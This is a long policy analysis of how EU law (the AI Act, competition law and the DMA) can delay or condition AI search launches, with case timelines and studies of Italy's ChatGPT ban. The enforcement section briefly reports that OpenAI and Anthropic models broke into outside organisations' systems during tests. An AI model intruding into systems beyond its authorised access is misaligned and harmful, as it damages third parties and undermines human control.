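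Most mistakes in AI search fit these rules poorly. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights as examples of systemic risk. A model that steered voters towards one party might count as harmful manipulation. A wrong medicine dose is harder to classify as a systemic risk, because the Act ties systemic risk to a model's high-impact capabilities, and a less capable model would probably get more doses wrong.

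The duties also depend on when the model was launched. Providers of models launched before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog. Google's 2026 models don't get this extra time. But not every update counts as a new model, because the Commission's guidelines treat a company's further work on a model it has already trained as part of the same model.

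### The model report and outside testing

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out a procedure for complying with Article 55. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories and Meta as the most prominent company that has not signed. Companies that do not sign must still meet the Act's duties in some other way, and the Commission has said they can expect more questions.

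Before a launch, a signatory to the code must complete a full risk assessment, decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and then explain the decision in a model report. If the risk is not acceptable, the code commits the company to holding the model back. This is the closest the system comes to refusing a launch, but the company sets the criteria for acceptable risk and applies them to its own product.

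The AI Office should receive the model report by the time the model goes on the market. A company acting in good faith may send a shorter interim report first and the complete one up to 15 working days later. Officials may therefore not see the full reasoning until three weeks after the public has started using the model.

The code also requires independent outside evaluators to evaluate the model as part of the assessment before launch, with two exceptions. A company can skip this step if the model is similar to, and at least as safe as, one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and found no qualified evaluator. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The evaluators' reports go into the model report, but an unfavorable one doesn't block the launch. After the launch, the company must give some independent evaluators free access to continue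 testing.

A signatory must update its report when a change undermines its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. If the company plans the change, it must finish updating the report before releasing the change. Giving a model new tools, such as web access, can undermine those reasons. But the evaluators would look for new dangerous abilities and would have no reason to count how often the linked pages support an answer.

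### Why search is not a high-risk use

The AI Act's conformity assessment procedure resembles product approval, but it applies only to "high-risk" systems. Some of these are safety parts of products such as medical devices. The others fall into eight areas listed in Annex III, which include biometrics, education, recruitment and policing but not general web search.

Which rules apply to a system depends on the purpose for which the company offers it. An AI search tool sold to employers for ranking job applicants would be high-risk. So would a system intended to influence how people vote, but a search engine that answers a question about polling day does not have that purpose, even if the answer is wrong. A service offered for diagnosing illness could count as a medical device, but Google Search does not become one just because people ask it about their symptoms.

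Classifying search as high-risk would have limited effect, because the providers of most Annex III systems assess their own products. Only biometric systems on that list currently need an outside assessor, according to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The same law, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the requirements for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. The Commission can add new uses to the annex without new legislation, but only within the eight existing areas, and general search would be hard to fit into any of them.

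AI search must meet the Act's transparency rules. A chatbot must make clear that the user is dealing with an AI, and providers must mark generated text in a form that machines can detect. WSGR Data Advisor notes that services already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the marking. A service that follows both rules could still give dangerous advice.

### Recital 118 and designated search engines

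Services designated under the DSA already have to manage their risks. Under Recital 118 in the AI Act's preamble, a model or system built into such a service should therefore be presumed to fulfil the Act's corresponding duties, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA does not cover.

Google's DSA assessment of AI Overviews, if done properly, should therefore normally also satisfy the AI Act's requirement to assess the same risks. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but it also means that for harm to public health or elections, the AI Act adds little to the DSA, which lets companies launch without consent.

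The presumption appears in a recital, which helps courts interpret a law but cannot cancel one of its articles. It covers only "corresponding" duties, and the DSA has no equivalent to the AI Act's rules on training-data summaries or on securing a model against theft. An assessment of a search engine could also easily miss the risk posed by a model's ability to help hackers.

It is also unclear how far the presumption extends beyond the search engine, but the sensible reading is that it covers only a model's use in the designated service. Google offers its Gemini models to outside developers, and a DSA assessment of Google Search would not examine those developers' products. Microsoft assesses Bing under the DSA, but when Bing runs on an OpenAI model, the AI Act's duties for that model fall on OpenAI. It would be strange if Microsoft's assessment of Bing released OpenAI from assessing a model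 it sells for hundreds of other purposes.

Recital 32 of the 2026 omnibus repeats the idea for AI systems. It makes the DSA's risk assessment, mitigation and audit the "first point of entry" for examining AI in a designated search engine, though the AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards.

### What the Commission can do about a model

The Commission has been able to enforce the duties of model providers since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information under Article 91. If these are not enough to judge whether the provider complies, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92, and may appoint outside experts for this.

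*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026), which sets out the procedure, allows the Commission to request access to a model's source code, its weights and the computers that run it. Officials can ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have, and can require the company to switch off logging so that it cannot see what they test. No outside tester of AI search has had similar access. But the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff shortly before the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

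Under *Article 93*, the European Commission "may request" that a provider comply with its basic duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A request to reduce a systemic risk requires an earlier evaluation that raised "serious and substantiated concern". Oddly, the article sets no such condition for a withdrawal, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably still ask why a milder measure would not have worked, and the Commission would struggle to answer without having tested the model.

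Before it makes a request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers during these talks to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to the settlements companies reach in competition cases, and warns that accepting vague promises would show providers that the office is reluctant to confront them.

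In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls informal "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice and says it may use formal powers when they are not sufficient. These dialogues are a reasonable way to improve a company's safety work over several years, but they will not stop a launch planned for next week.

### Does a "request" bind the company?

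The word "request" suggests that a company may decline. Article 93 supports that reading, since it provides for a formal decision only to make a company's own promises binding. The DSA, by contrast, lets the Commission "order" interim measures.

Although Article 93 uses the word "request", Article 101 implies that providers must comply. It allows the Commission to fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a measure requested under Article 93. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet. A provider can presumably challenge the request in the EU's courts, as it could any other binding act.

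If the company refuses the request, the Commission has to start a separate procedure to fine it, and the model can stay available in the meantime. Article 101 doesn't provide for daily penalties that grow until a model provider complies. The implementing regulation mentions such payments in its rules on time limits, but the Commission cannot create a penalty that the Act leaves out. A rich company might decide that a few more months on the market are worth the risk of a fine, though defying a regulator it has to deal with for years would be dangerous.

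The effect of a withdrawal also depends on how the model is distributed. A company that runs its model on its own servers can switch off access in Europe. A provider can't retrieve weights that people have already downloaded, so recalling an open-weight model would mostly stop the provider from distributing more copies.

### An emergency order with a doubtful legal basis

Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation gives the Commission a stronger power that Article 93 does not mention. The Commission may order interim measures by decision, including keeping a general-purpose model off the market. It can do so only if there is a prima facie infringement of the AI Act and the case is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The regulation took effect on 10 August 2026.

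Unlike the DSA, the regulation lets the Commission do this before it opens formal proceedings. It also sets no maximum duration, whereas a data protection authority that bypasses the lead authority can act for at most three months, and an interim measure under the DSA must last for a specified time. An indefinite order against a model would be hard to defend as proportionate, so the Commission would be wise to include an end date or a review, though the regulation requires neither.

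A company would probably challenge the order by arguing that the Commission had no right to create this power. The regulation is an implementing act, which can fill in the details of a law but not add to its essential parts. It relies on Articles 92(6) and 101(6) of the AI Act, which let the Commission set the arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to a fine. Neither article mentions an order to keep a model off the market.

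The Commission has a decent reply in *Camera Care* (1980), where the Court of Justice accepted that the Commission could order interim measures in competition cases, although the regulation then in force did not mention them. The court reasoned that without such orders, a final decision might come too late to be useful. The comparison is weakened by the fact that the Commission could already order companies to end a competition infringement, so a temporary order was a smaller version of a power it had. Under the AI Act it can only "request" a withdrawal. A court could accept the power in an obvious emergency and still reject it in a marginal case, so the facts of the first case matter a good deal.

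The penalty for ignoring an interim order is uncertain too. Article 101 allows fines for breaching the Act or ignoring a request under Article 93, but does not mention interim orders. The Commission would have to show that the order counted as an Article 93 measure, or fine the company for the original infringement.

### The shortest route to withdrawal

The AI Act gives model providers the procedural rights of EU product-safety law. These normally include at least ten working days to comment before an authority acts. In urgent cases, the authority may act first and hear the provider as soon as possible afterwards. If the Commission wants to impose a fine, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply.

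| Route | Minimum time in the rules | Realistic time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim order | None, if the case is urgent | 1 to 2 weeks | The Commission may lack the power |
| Request under Article 93 | 10 working days for comments, unless urgent | 4 to 8 weeks | The company can refuse and wait for a fine |
| Fine after a refusal | 21 days to answer preliminary findings | Many months | It does not itself remove the model |

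The realistic times are estimates, and they assume that the Commission already has good evidence. The best comparison for the interim order is TikTok Lite, where the Commission threatened a suspension five days after its first question. The estimate for a request allows a week or two for the company to hand over documents, two weeks for its comments, and time for officials to write the decision. An evaluation of the model would take longer. If the company refused, fining it would involve rules on access to the file, disputes over business secrets and possible extensions. DSA cases with similar safeguards have taken years.

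The shortest realistic route to withdrawal takes about two weeks, if the evidence is clear and the company obeys. The easiest case would be a systemic-risk model launched without any evaluation, just as TikTok Lite was an easy case because its risk assessment was missing. A model that still invented polling dates after careful evaluation by its provider would be among the hardest cases, because the Commission would first have to explain which duty the provider had broken.

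Acting before a launch is harder still. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model is on the market, and most duties apply to companies that place one there. The Commission could act on a company's failure to notify it of a model, because the duty to notify can apply during training. Otherwise it might have to wait until launch day.

### Stronger powers over the search feature itself

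The omnibus gave the Commission more authority over AI systems, the products that companies build with models. The new Article 75(1) makes the AI Office "exclusively competent" to enforce the AI Act for two kinds of systems. The first is systems developed by the same company or corporate group as their model, with exceptions for products such as medical devices and for areas such as policing. The second is systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine designated under the DSA.

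| Service | Same company makes model and system? | Part of a designated search engine? | Who enforces the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's AI Overviews | Yes | Yes | AI Office |
| Copilot in Bing, using an OpenAI model | No | Yes | AI Office |
| ChatGPT | Yes | Yes, at least its search function | AI Office |
| A small search chatbot using another company's model | No | No | National authority |

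The AI Office has jurisdiction over ChatGPT because OpenAI makes both the model and the chatbot, however lawyers settle the DSA dispute over search and conversation. The Act defines the AI Office as a function of the Commission (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 75a*), so its decisions are legally the Commission's.

The competence is therefore exclusive, but only under the AI Act, and data protection authorities keep their own powers. The exclusivity applies to companies that provide these systems, but not to most businesses that use them. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to investigate, and the office has four months to say whether it will act. Four months is slow, but a national referral under the DSA has no deadline.

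Article 75a gives the AI Office the powers of a national product-safety authority. The office can demand access to a system, inspect offices and order a company to keep documents. It can also order the withdrawal of a system, whereas Article 93 only lets it request the withdrawal of a model. It must tell the national authorities concerned before it restricts a system, but it doesn't need their consent. If a company ignores an order, the office can add daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover, which the rules on models don't provide for.

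The Act imposes very few duties that AI search systems could breach. They are not high-risk, so mainly the transparency rules and the list of banned practices apply. The AI Office could order a search chatbot off the market if it broke the new ban on sexual deepfakes, which since 2 December 2026 has required companies to take reasonable safety measures against foreseeable misuse. It could not order one off the market for giving wrong medicine doses, because no comparable rule covers them. If legislators wanted the EU to be able to hold back AI search, adding one specific duty like the deepfake rule would probably achieve more than adding another enforcement power.

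The omnibus also makes it harder to use the two laws together. Under recital 32, the Commission may use information from a DSA case in an AI Act case, or the reverse, only if the company agrees. The AI Office can request the same documents again under its own powers, but this takes time in an emergency.

### A small role before launch

The Commission gained one role in assessment before launch, but it won't apply to ordinary AI search. Article 75(1e) makes the AI Office responsible for testing the high-risk systems it supervises when the Act requires an outside assessment. These systems cannot go on the market without that assessment. The Commission must delegate the work to notified bodies, the independent organisations that certify products under EU law, and the company pays them.

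AI search does not meet the first condition because it is not high-risk. A search engine that added a tool for identifying strangers from their photos might meet both conditions, once the high-risk rules apply. Legislators chose to limit the arrangement to other products, but it shows that EU law can provide for an outside check before launch, run under the Commission's authority and paid for by the company.

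### Four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers. The questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, who represents model providers and had found the office very cooperative until then. The Act's copyright duty does not protect publishers from losing visitors to AI answers, though the copyright questions may still interest them.

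During tests in the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the systems of outside organisations. These incidents are the first serious test of whether the EU can keep a general-purpose model off the market, though they have nothing to do with search. On 11 September, a Commission spokesperson said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission also called a special meeting of its scientific panel on 9 October to discuss loss of control (European Commission, *AI scientific panel*).

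OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Commission was still assessing the replies in early December. Formal proceedings could open that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

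More than four months after the incidents became public, the Commission had only asked questions. The US government had forced Anthropic's models offline within three days of their release in June. But the Commission would have had trouble showing the urgency that an interim order requires, because the incidents in the summer tests were over by the time it wrote to the companies.

The case may settle how early the Commission can intervene. Lawyers quoted in the press argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers these tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the courts accept that view, the Commission could find an infringement while a model is still in internal research, and would have a much stronger basis for keeping it off the market.

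## Can competition law halt or change a rollout?

In June 2026 the European Commission used competition law to order Meta to let rival AI assistants back onto WhatsApp. This was the kind of emergency order the Commission had threatened against TikTok Lite under the DSA, but it took six months to prepare, and it restored access to chatbots rather than restricting it. Publishers had asked for an emergency order on Google's AI Overviews a year before the Meta order, and by early December 2026 the Commission had not announced one.

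### Emergency orders under Article 8

To prove that a company has abused a dominant position, the Commission has to define a market, show that the company dominates it, and show that the company's conduct harms competition or exploits the people who depend on it. This takes almost four years on average, according to a review for the Commission cited in *WhatsApp as a Stress Test for Interim Measures in EU’s Competition Law* (Kirkwood, 2026). The Commission opened its case on Google's shopping service in 2010 and decided it in 2017, and Google's court challenge lasted until 2024.

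Article 8 of Regulation 1/2003, which sets out how the Commission enforces competition law, lets it order interim measures before it reaches a final decision. The Commission must find an infringement "at first sight" and an urgent need to act because of the risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition. The order must also be proportionate. A company that ignores it risks a fine of up to 10% of its annual turnover, plus daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover.

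Irreparable harm is the hardest requirement to meet. A court can usually compensate a company for lost income later, so the Commission has to show damage to the market itself, for instance that competitors will leave it and not return. Kirkwood reports that several people interviewed for the same review, including a Commission case manager, considered this standard too burdensome.

The Commission has used Article 8 only twice since the regulation took effect in 2004, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019 and against Meta. It had also ordered interim measures in 2001, under older rules, against the data company IMS Health. The law firm Steptoe's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants* reports that a court suspended that order within a few months because it seriously doubted the Commission's legal reasoning and did not think the harm was irreparable. The Commission eventually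 withdrew it. The Broadcom decision was more encouraging for future complainants, because the Commission concluded that the harm may build up gradually and need not be an immediate threat.

### WhatsApp and rival AI assistants

Businesses exchange messages with customers through an interface called the WhatsApp for Business API. AI companies also used it to offer chatbots inside WhatsApp, including ChatGPT from December 2024. OpenAI said 50 million people used ChatGPT this way. On 15 October 2025, Meta banned general-purpose AI assistants from the interface. The ban applied immediately to new assistants and from 15 January 2026 to existing ones, while Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, remained available in WhatsApp.

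Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, acted first. It is separate from AGCOM, the communications regulator that referred AI Overviews to the Commission. The AGCM had been investigating Meta AI's place in WhatsApp since July, and on 25 November it announced that it was extending the case to the ban and starting a procedure for interim measures. Meta had a week to respond, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures*. The AGCM issued its order on 24 December, 29 days after the announcement and three weeks before existing assistants had to leave WhatsApp.

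The Commission's case covered the other member states at first.

- 4 December 2025: The Commission opens its investigation.
- 15 January 2026: The ban takes effect for existing assistants.
- 9 February: The Commission sends Meta its objections and says it intends to impose interim measures.
- 4 March: Meta replaces the ban with a fee for each message.
- 15 April: The Commission sends further objections, finding at first sight that the fee amounts to a ban, and adds Italy to the case.
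- 5 May: Meta defends itself at a hearing.
- 9 June: The Commission orders Meta to restore free access within five working days.

The Commission took 187 days from opening the case to issue the order. Rival assistants were banned or subject to the fee for 145 of those days, so the order restored the earlier situation rather than preserving it.

National authorities often move faster than the Commission because their legal thresholds are lower and their procedures shorter. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Global convergence on the use of interim measures in competition law* explains that the Commission follows largely the same steps for an interim order as for a final decision, including access to the file, written replies and an oral hearing. Brazil's authority also acted quickly, on 12 January, but a court soon suspended its order.

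Italy's quick order achieved less than it first seemed to. Meta complied by admitting rival assistants in Italy for a fee, and later did the same in the rest of the EU. *The price of an open door (WhatsApp AI assistants, AT.41034)* (Schrepel, 2026) gives the European fee as €0.0490 to €0.1323 per message, depending on the country. Sending one user ten replies a day would have cost an assistant's provider about €15 a month at the lowest rate and €40 at the highest, which is a lot for a service that many people use for free.

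Meta's switch from a ban to a fee also delayed the Commission, because officials had to write new objections 65 days after the first ones. Google could cause similar delays in a case about AI Overviews by changing the feature's design whenever an order seemed close.

Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, stressed how little the order demanded: "We just ask Meta to go back to what they were doing" (*Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, 2026). The order lasts until the investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest.

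*EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) reports that Meta calls the order "regulatory overreach" and argues that OpenAI and other very large companies now get for free a service that European businesses pay for. Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August, according to Slaughter and May, the law firm advising it. An appeal does not suspend the order unless the court decides that it should.

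The appeal will probably depend on whether WhatsApp is indispensable to rivals. Under *Bronner*, a 1998 judgment, a dominant company normally has to share its infrastructure only if competitors cannot do without it. Steptoe expected this to be a decisive question in the main investigation. But Schrepel, who analysed the full decision after the Commission published it in October, reports that the Commission set this test aside. It relied instead on *Android Auto*, a 2025 judgment under which access need not be indispensable if a company built its infrastructure for others to use. Schrepel found no earlier Commission decision that applied this reasoning, and no earlier order in an abuse case that required access to be free.

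The order leaves Meta AI in WhatsApp and does not slow its development. The Italian authority's November plan came closer to a pause, because it would also have barred Meta from changing WhatsApp in ways that made Meta AI more prominent at competitors' expense. A similar measure could freeze the rollout of an AI search feature at its current size, but the authority would have to show that a wider rollout would damage competition, and evidence that the feature gives wrong medical advice would not show that.

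### The publishers' complaint against Google

On 30 June 2025, the Independent Publishers Alliance, the Movement for an Open Web and the British non-profit Foxglove complained to the Commission about AI Overviews, according to Reuters' *Google's AI Overviews hit by EU antitrust complaint from independent publishers*. They argued that publishers could not keep their articles out of the summaries without disappearing from ordinary search results, and asked for an interim measure. Google replied that it sent billions of clicks to websites every day and that claims about lost traffic often relied on incomplete and skewed data.

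The Commission opened a formal investigation 162 days later, on 9 December 2025, five days after it opened the WhatsApp case. Loyens & Loeff (2025), a law firm, describes two theories of abuse. The first is that Google imposes unfair terms by using publishers' work in AI Overviews and AI Mode without appropriate payment or a real chance to refuse. The second is that Google gives itself privileged access to content, including YouTube videos, that rival AI developers can't use.

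The investigation did not stop the rollout. Google launched its AI answers in France on 22 July 2026, more than seven months into the case.

### Does Google's opt-out help?

In June 2026, Google introduced a way for publishers to opt out of its AI search features without affecting their ordinary rankings. In July, the Commission asked publishers whether they planned to use it and what would persuade them to, with replies due by 28 August, according to The Next Web's *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use*. The Commission also asked about Google's decision in May to merge AI Overviews and AI Mode, which leaves publishers fewer separate features to accept or refuse.

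The opt-out addresses the publishers' complaint as written, but it probably won't bring back many readers. If one newspaper leaves, Google can still summarise the same news from another newspaper's article. The user still gets an AI answer and has as little reason as before to click on the results below it. The newspaper that left also loses its link inside the answer. Publishers would have much more bargaining power if most of them left together, but each one does better by staying while the others leave. They may also need legal advice before agreeing to leave together, since competition law restricts collective boycotts.

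That is why some publishers want payment. In August, a French press association asked France's competition authority to make Google pay for AI Overviews (Stanciuc, 2026, *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay*). The Commission's own case may obstruct this request, because national authorities normally can't apply EU competition law to conduct once the Commission has opened proceedings on it. Publishers may therefore have lost access to the faster national authorities when the Commission took up their complaint.

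In the latest reported step in the EU case, five French groups announced a complaint to the Commission on 29 October 2026, with evidence gathered since the July launch. The groups represent publishers including magazines, specialist publications and online news sites. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* that they have not published the complaint and that their statement contains no traffic figures. The investigation has no legal deadline.

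### Could the Commission order Google to act sooner?

The WhatsApp order makes an interim measure against Google more plausible, but the publishers' case is harder. Meta had changed its policy on a known date and could reverse the change. An equivalent order would require Google to switch off AI Overviews long after their launch. An order to pay publishers could not restore an earlier price, because there was none. Schrepel notes that even in the WhatsApp case, the Commission left open what fee Meta could lawfully charge.

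Publishers would also have to link their losses to irreparable harm to competition. Agarwal and Sen's experiment is good evidence that AI Overviews reduce clicks, but a newspaper's lost income is not enough by itself. The second theory may work better, because rival AI search services could fall permanently behind if only Google can use certain content. The usual remedy would be to give those rivals access to the content, which could let more companies offer AI answers.

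Requiring Google to offer publishers an opt-out used to be the easiest interim measure to defend, since it would have given them a choice and left the feature running. Google has now introduced an opt-out voluntarily. If the Commission still wants a quick order, the publishers' answers to its questionnaire could help it show that this opt-out has little practical value. It might then require Google to let publishers refuse AI summaries but keep a prominent link, which would change the feature without withdrawing it from anyone.

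### What the Digital Markets Act covers

Under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the Commission can avoid most of this work, because a gatekeeper such as Google must follow a fixed list of rules without proof of dominance or harm. Article 24 also allows interim measures, but only if the gatekeeper appears at first sight to have broken one of those rules. Steptoe points out that none of the DMA's rules properly fitted Meta's ban on chatbots, which is why the Commission used ordinary competition law. Article 24 has one advantage for publishers over Article 8 of Regulation 1/2003, because it covers serious and irreparable damage to a gatekeeper's business users, which for a search engine include commercial websites.

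The ban on self-preferencing in Article 6(5) seems the most obvious rule to use against AI Overviews. It prohibits a gatekeeper from ranking its own services more favourably than rivals' similar services. On 23 July 2026, the Commission found that Google had broken this rule and fined it €460 million. The decision covers nine services, including flight and hotel comparison, translation, sports results and games, but it does not cover AI Overviews (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*).

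The Commission's test had three conditions: Google offers a service distinct from its search engine and shows it with the search results, other companies offer similar services that also appear there, and Google treats its own service more favourably. A feature counts as distinct if it lets people do something other than search, such as play solitaire, or compare offers with a view to buying. It can also count as distinct if Google fills it from a limited set of sources instead of the open web. The sports results counted as distinct because Google relied mostly on licensed data.

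AI Overviews are unlikely to meet the first condition. Google writes them from pages it finds by searching the web, and they answer the user's query, so they look like part of the search engine. Google described them to AGCOM as functions of Google Search, which helps it here but not under the DSA. However, if Google licensed articles from publishers and wrote its news answers mostly from those, the answers would start to resemble the sports results, and Google would face a greater risk of a self-preferencing case.

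Article 6(12) may suit publishers better. It requires a gatekeeper to give business users fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory conditions of access to its search engine. Before June 2026, publishers could argue that they had to let Google use their articles in AI answers in order to appear in search. The opt-out weakens that argument, so publishers would now have to show that the choice is unfair in practice.

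The ranking case was slow despite a fixed list of rules. The European Commission opened proceedings on 25 March 2024 and sent preliminary findings almost a year later (*Commission Implementing Decision of 23.7.2026*, 2026). It issued the final decision 850 days after opening the case. By then, Google had introduced AI Overviews and AI Mode across much of the EU.

The Commission's other DMA decisions of July 2026 will help more companies offer AI search. On 16 July, it ordered Google to share search data with competitors from January 2027, according to Euronews' *EU orders Google to share search data, open Android to AI rivals* (2026). Rival search engines and AI chatbots will get daily records at cost-based prices, and Google lost its bid to remove more than 90% of unique queries from the data (Rijo, 2026, *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*). A second decision requires Google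 to give competing AI assistants equal access to Android phone features. Most of those changes are due by 1 August 2027, according to Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point*.

With better data, a smaller chatbot might give better answers to unusual questions. But neither decision requires a company to show that its answers are accurate before it gets access.

### Conditions without a halt in Britain and Turkey

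The three groups that complained in Brussels also complained to Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). A 2024 law lets the CMA set rules for companies it has designated as having "strategic market status", and it designated Google's search business in October 2025. The CMA doesn't have to prove an abuse first, so it avoids the longest part of an ordinary case. In June 2026, about a year after the complaint, it ordered Google to let publishers opt out of its AI search features.

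The Next Web reports that Google announced its worldwide opt-out on the same day a British authority made one compulsory in Britain. This gave European publishers the choice they had requested from the Commission. But no EU decision requires the opt-out, so Google could in principle withdraw or weaken it in the EU.

The British requirement did not interrupt AI Overviews. People in Britain can still get a summary of any news story for which Google has other sources. The requirement covers publishers' consent and does not address the accuracy of the answers.

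Turkey's Competition Board went slightly further and acted faster, adopting interim measures on 8 October 2026, 42 days after it opened a preliminary inquiry on 27 August. Google must let news publishers refuse the use of their content in AI answers without losing visibility elsewhere in its services. It must also avoid discriminating between publishers and reflect the economic value of their content, according to *Turkey forces Google to let news sites exit AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026). The authority announced the order only on 2 November, along with a full investigation.

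| Case | Opened | Decision | Days | Effect on the AI product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, WhatsApp | 25 November 2025 | 24 December 2025 | 29 | Rival assistants stayed, for a fee |
| Turkey, AI Overviews and AI Mode | 27 August 2026 | 8 October 2026 | 42 | Both stay; publishers may refuse |
| Commission, WhatsApp | 4 December 2025 | 9 June 2026 | 187 | Meta must readmit rival assistants free of charge |
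| Commission, Google Search ranking (DMA) | 25 March 2024 | 23 July 2026 | 850 | None; AI Overviews not covered |
| Commission, AI Overviews and AI Mode | 9 December 2025 | No interim order by 5 December 2026 | 361 so far | Both stay |

The Italian figure is measured from the start of the interim procedure, so it excludes the previous four months, when the AGCM was already studying Meta AI.

Turkey's requirement on economic value could matter more to publishers than the opt-out, because it could let a newspaper stay in the AI answers and be paid. But Rijo found no deadline or technical method in the announcement. Until someone decides how much an article is worth to an AI answer, Google and the publishers can each claim that their own figure complies.

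## What happens when a launch is delayed?

Economists have studied one halt to an AI service in detail, the four weeks in 2023 when Italians could not use ChatGPT. They disagree about whether software developers got less done without it. Google's delays in launching AI services in Europe lasted far longer, but there is much less evidence about their benefits and harms.

### Italy without ChatGPT

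Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, published the first estimate while the ban was still in force. They compared more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where developers store and share code, in Italy, Austria and France. They subtracted the change in the other two countries from the change in Italy to remove the effect of anything that affected all three. On the first two working days of the ban, Italian developers who belonged to a company or other organisation were about 50% less likely to publish a release (a version of a program ready for others to install), but the difference disappeared after that.

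The 50% fall was small in absolute terms. Only about 2.4% of these developers published a release on a normal day, so the fall was 1.2 percentage points. Their total activity on the site did not clearly change, and developers without an affiliation showed no effect.

The same economists later replaced this paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). It covered more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and looked at four working days before and after the ban began. Overall output did not change significantly, but developers with newer accounts were about 10% more likely to do productive work in the first two working days of the ban, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. One possible explanation is that ChatGPT's faulty code had been slowing beginners down, though Kreitmeir and Raschky concede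 that ChatGPT may simply have distracted them.

*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The study followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks, including the four weeks after ChatGPT returned. Italian developers' output fell by 6.4% during the ban and then recovered. Output from the quarter with the newest accounts fell by 15.2% and had not fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT returned.

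Bonabi and colleagues criticise the earlier work for covering too few days. That can't fully explain why the results differ, because they estimate a fall of 8.7% in the first week alone. The two papers also use different comparison countries. The main measure in one is whether a developer was active on a given day, and in the other it is how much each developer did in a week. The longer study is the better guide to a month-long ban, but its weekly figures are erratic. Output was clearly below normal in the first week and, less certainly, in the fourth.

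Many Italians looked for a way around the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky estimated from Google's data that searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can hide a user's location, rose by 52 points on a 100-point scale on the first working day. The use of "bridges", hidden entry points to the Tor anonymity network, rose by about 10% that week. *Unpopular Policies, Ineffective Bans* (Bolici, Varone and Diana, 2024) found mostly negative views of the ban in 15,005 Italian posts on X. But it selected posts containing words such as "VPN", "ban" and "alternative", which probably exaggerates both the anger and the evasion. None of these figures measures how many people regained access to ChatGPT. If many did, the studies understate the harm of losing it completely.

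Investors reacted more strongly than developers. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that shares in Italian firms whose work ChatGPT could most easily do or assist underperformed by around 9% during the ban. The Italian market as a whole did not change significantly. A 9% loss seems far too large to be explained by four weeks without ChatGPT, and the shares did not recover in the two months after it returned. Investors may have feared further restrictions, in which case the figure reflects uncertainty about regulation more than lost work.

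The evidence on financial analysts is firmer. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared analysts in Italy with foreign analysts who covered the same companies. Those in Italy published fewer earnings forecasts during the ban, and forecasts became less accurate.

These studies measure only costs. The benefits of the ban, such as better privacy notices and a right to object to training, don't appear in share prices or code. The costs are also a poor guide to pausing AI search before launch, because people would still have Google's links and would lose nothing they already relied on.

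### Why did Europe get Google's AI answers later?

| Feature | United States | First EU countries | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Overviews | May 2024 | March 2025 | July 2026 |
| AI Mode | May 2025 | October 2025 | July 2026 |

The first EU countries waited about ten months for AI Overviews and five for AI Mode. By October 2025, AI Overviews had reached every member state except France, according to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025). France got them nearly 16 months later than Germany, Italy and six other EU countries.

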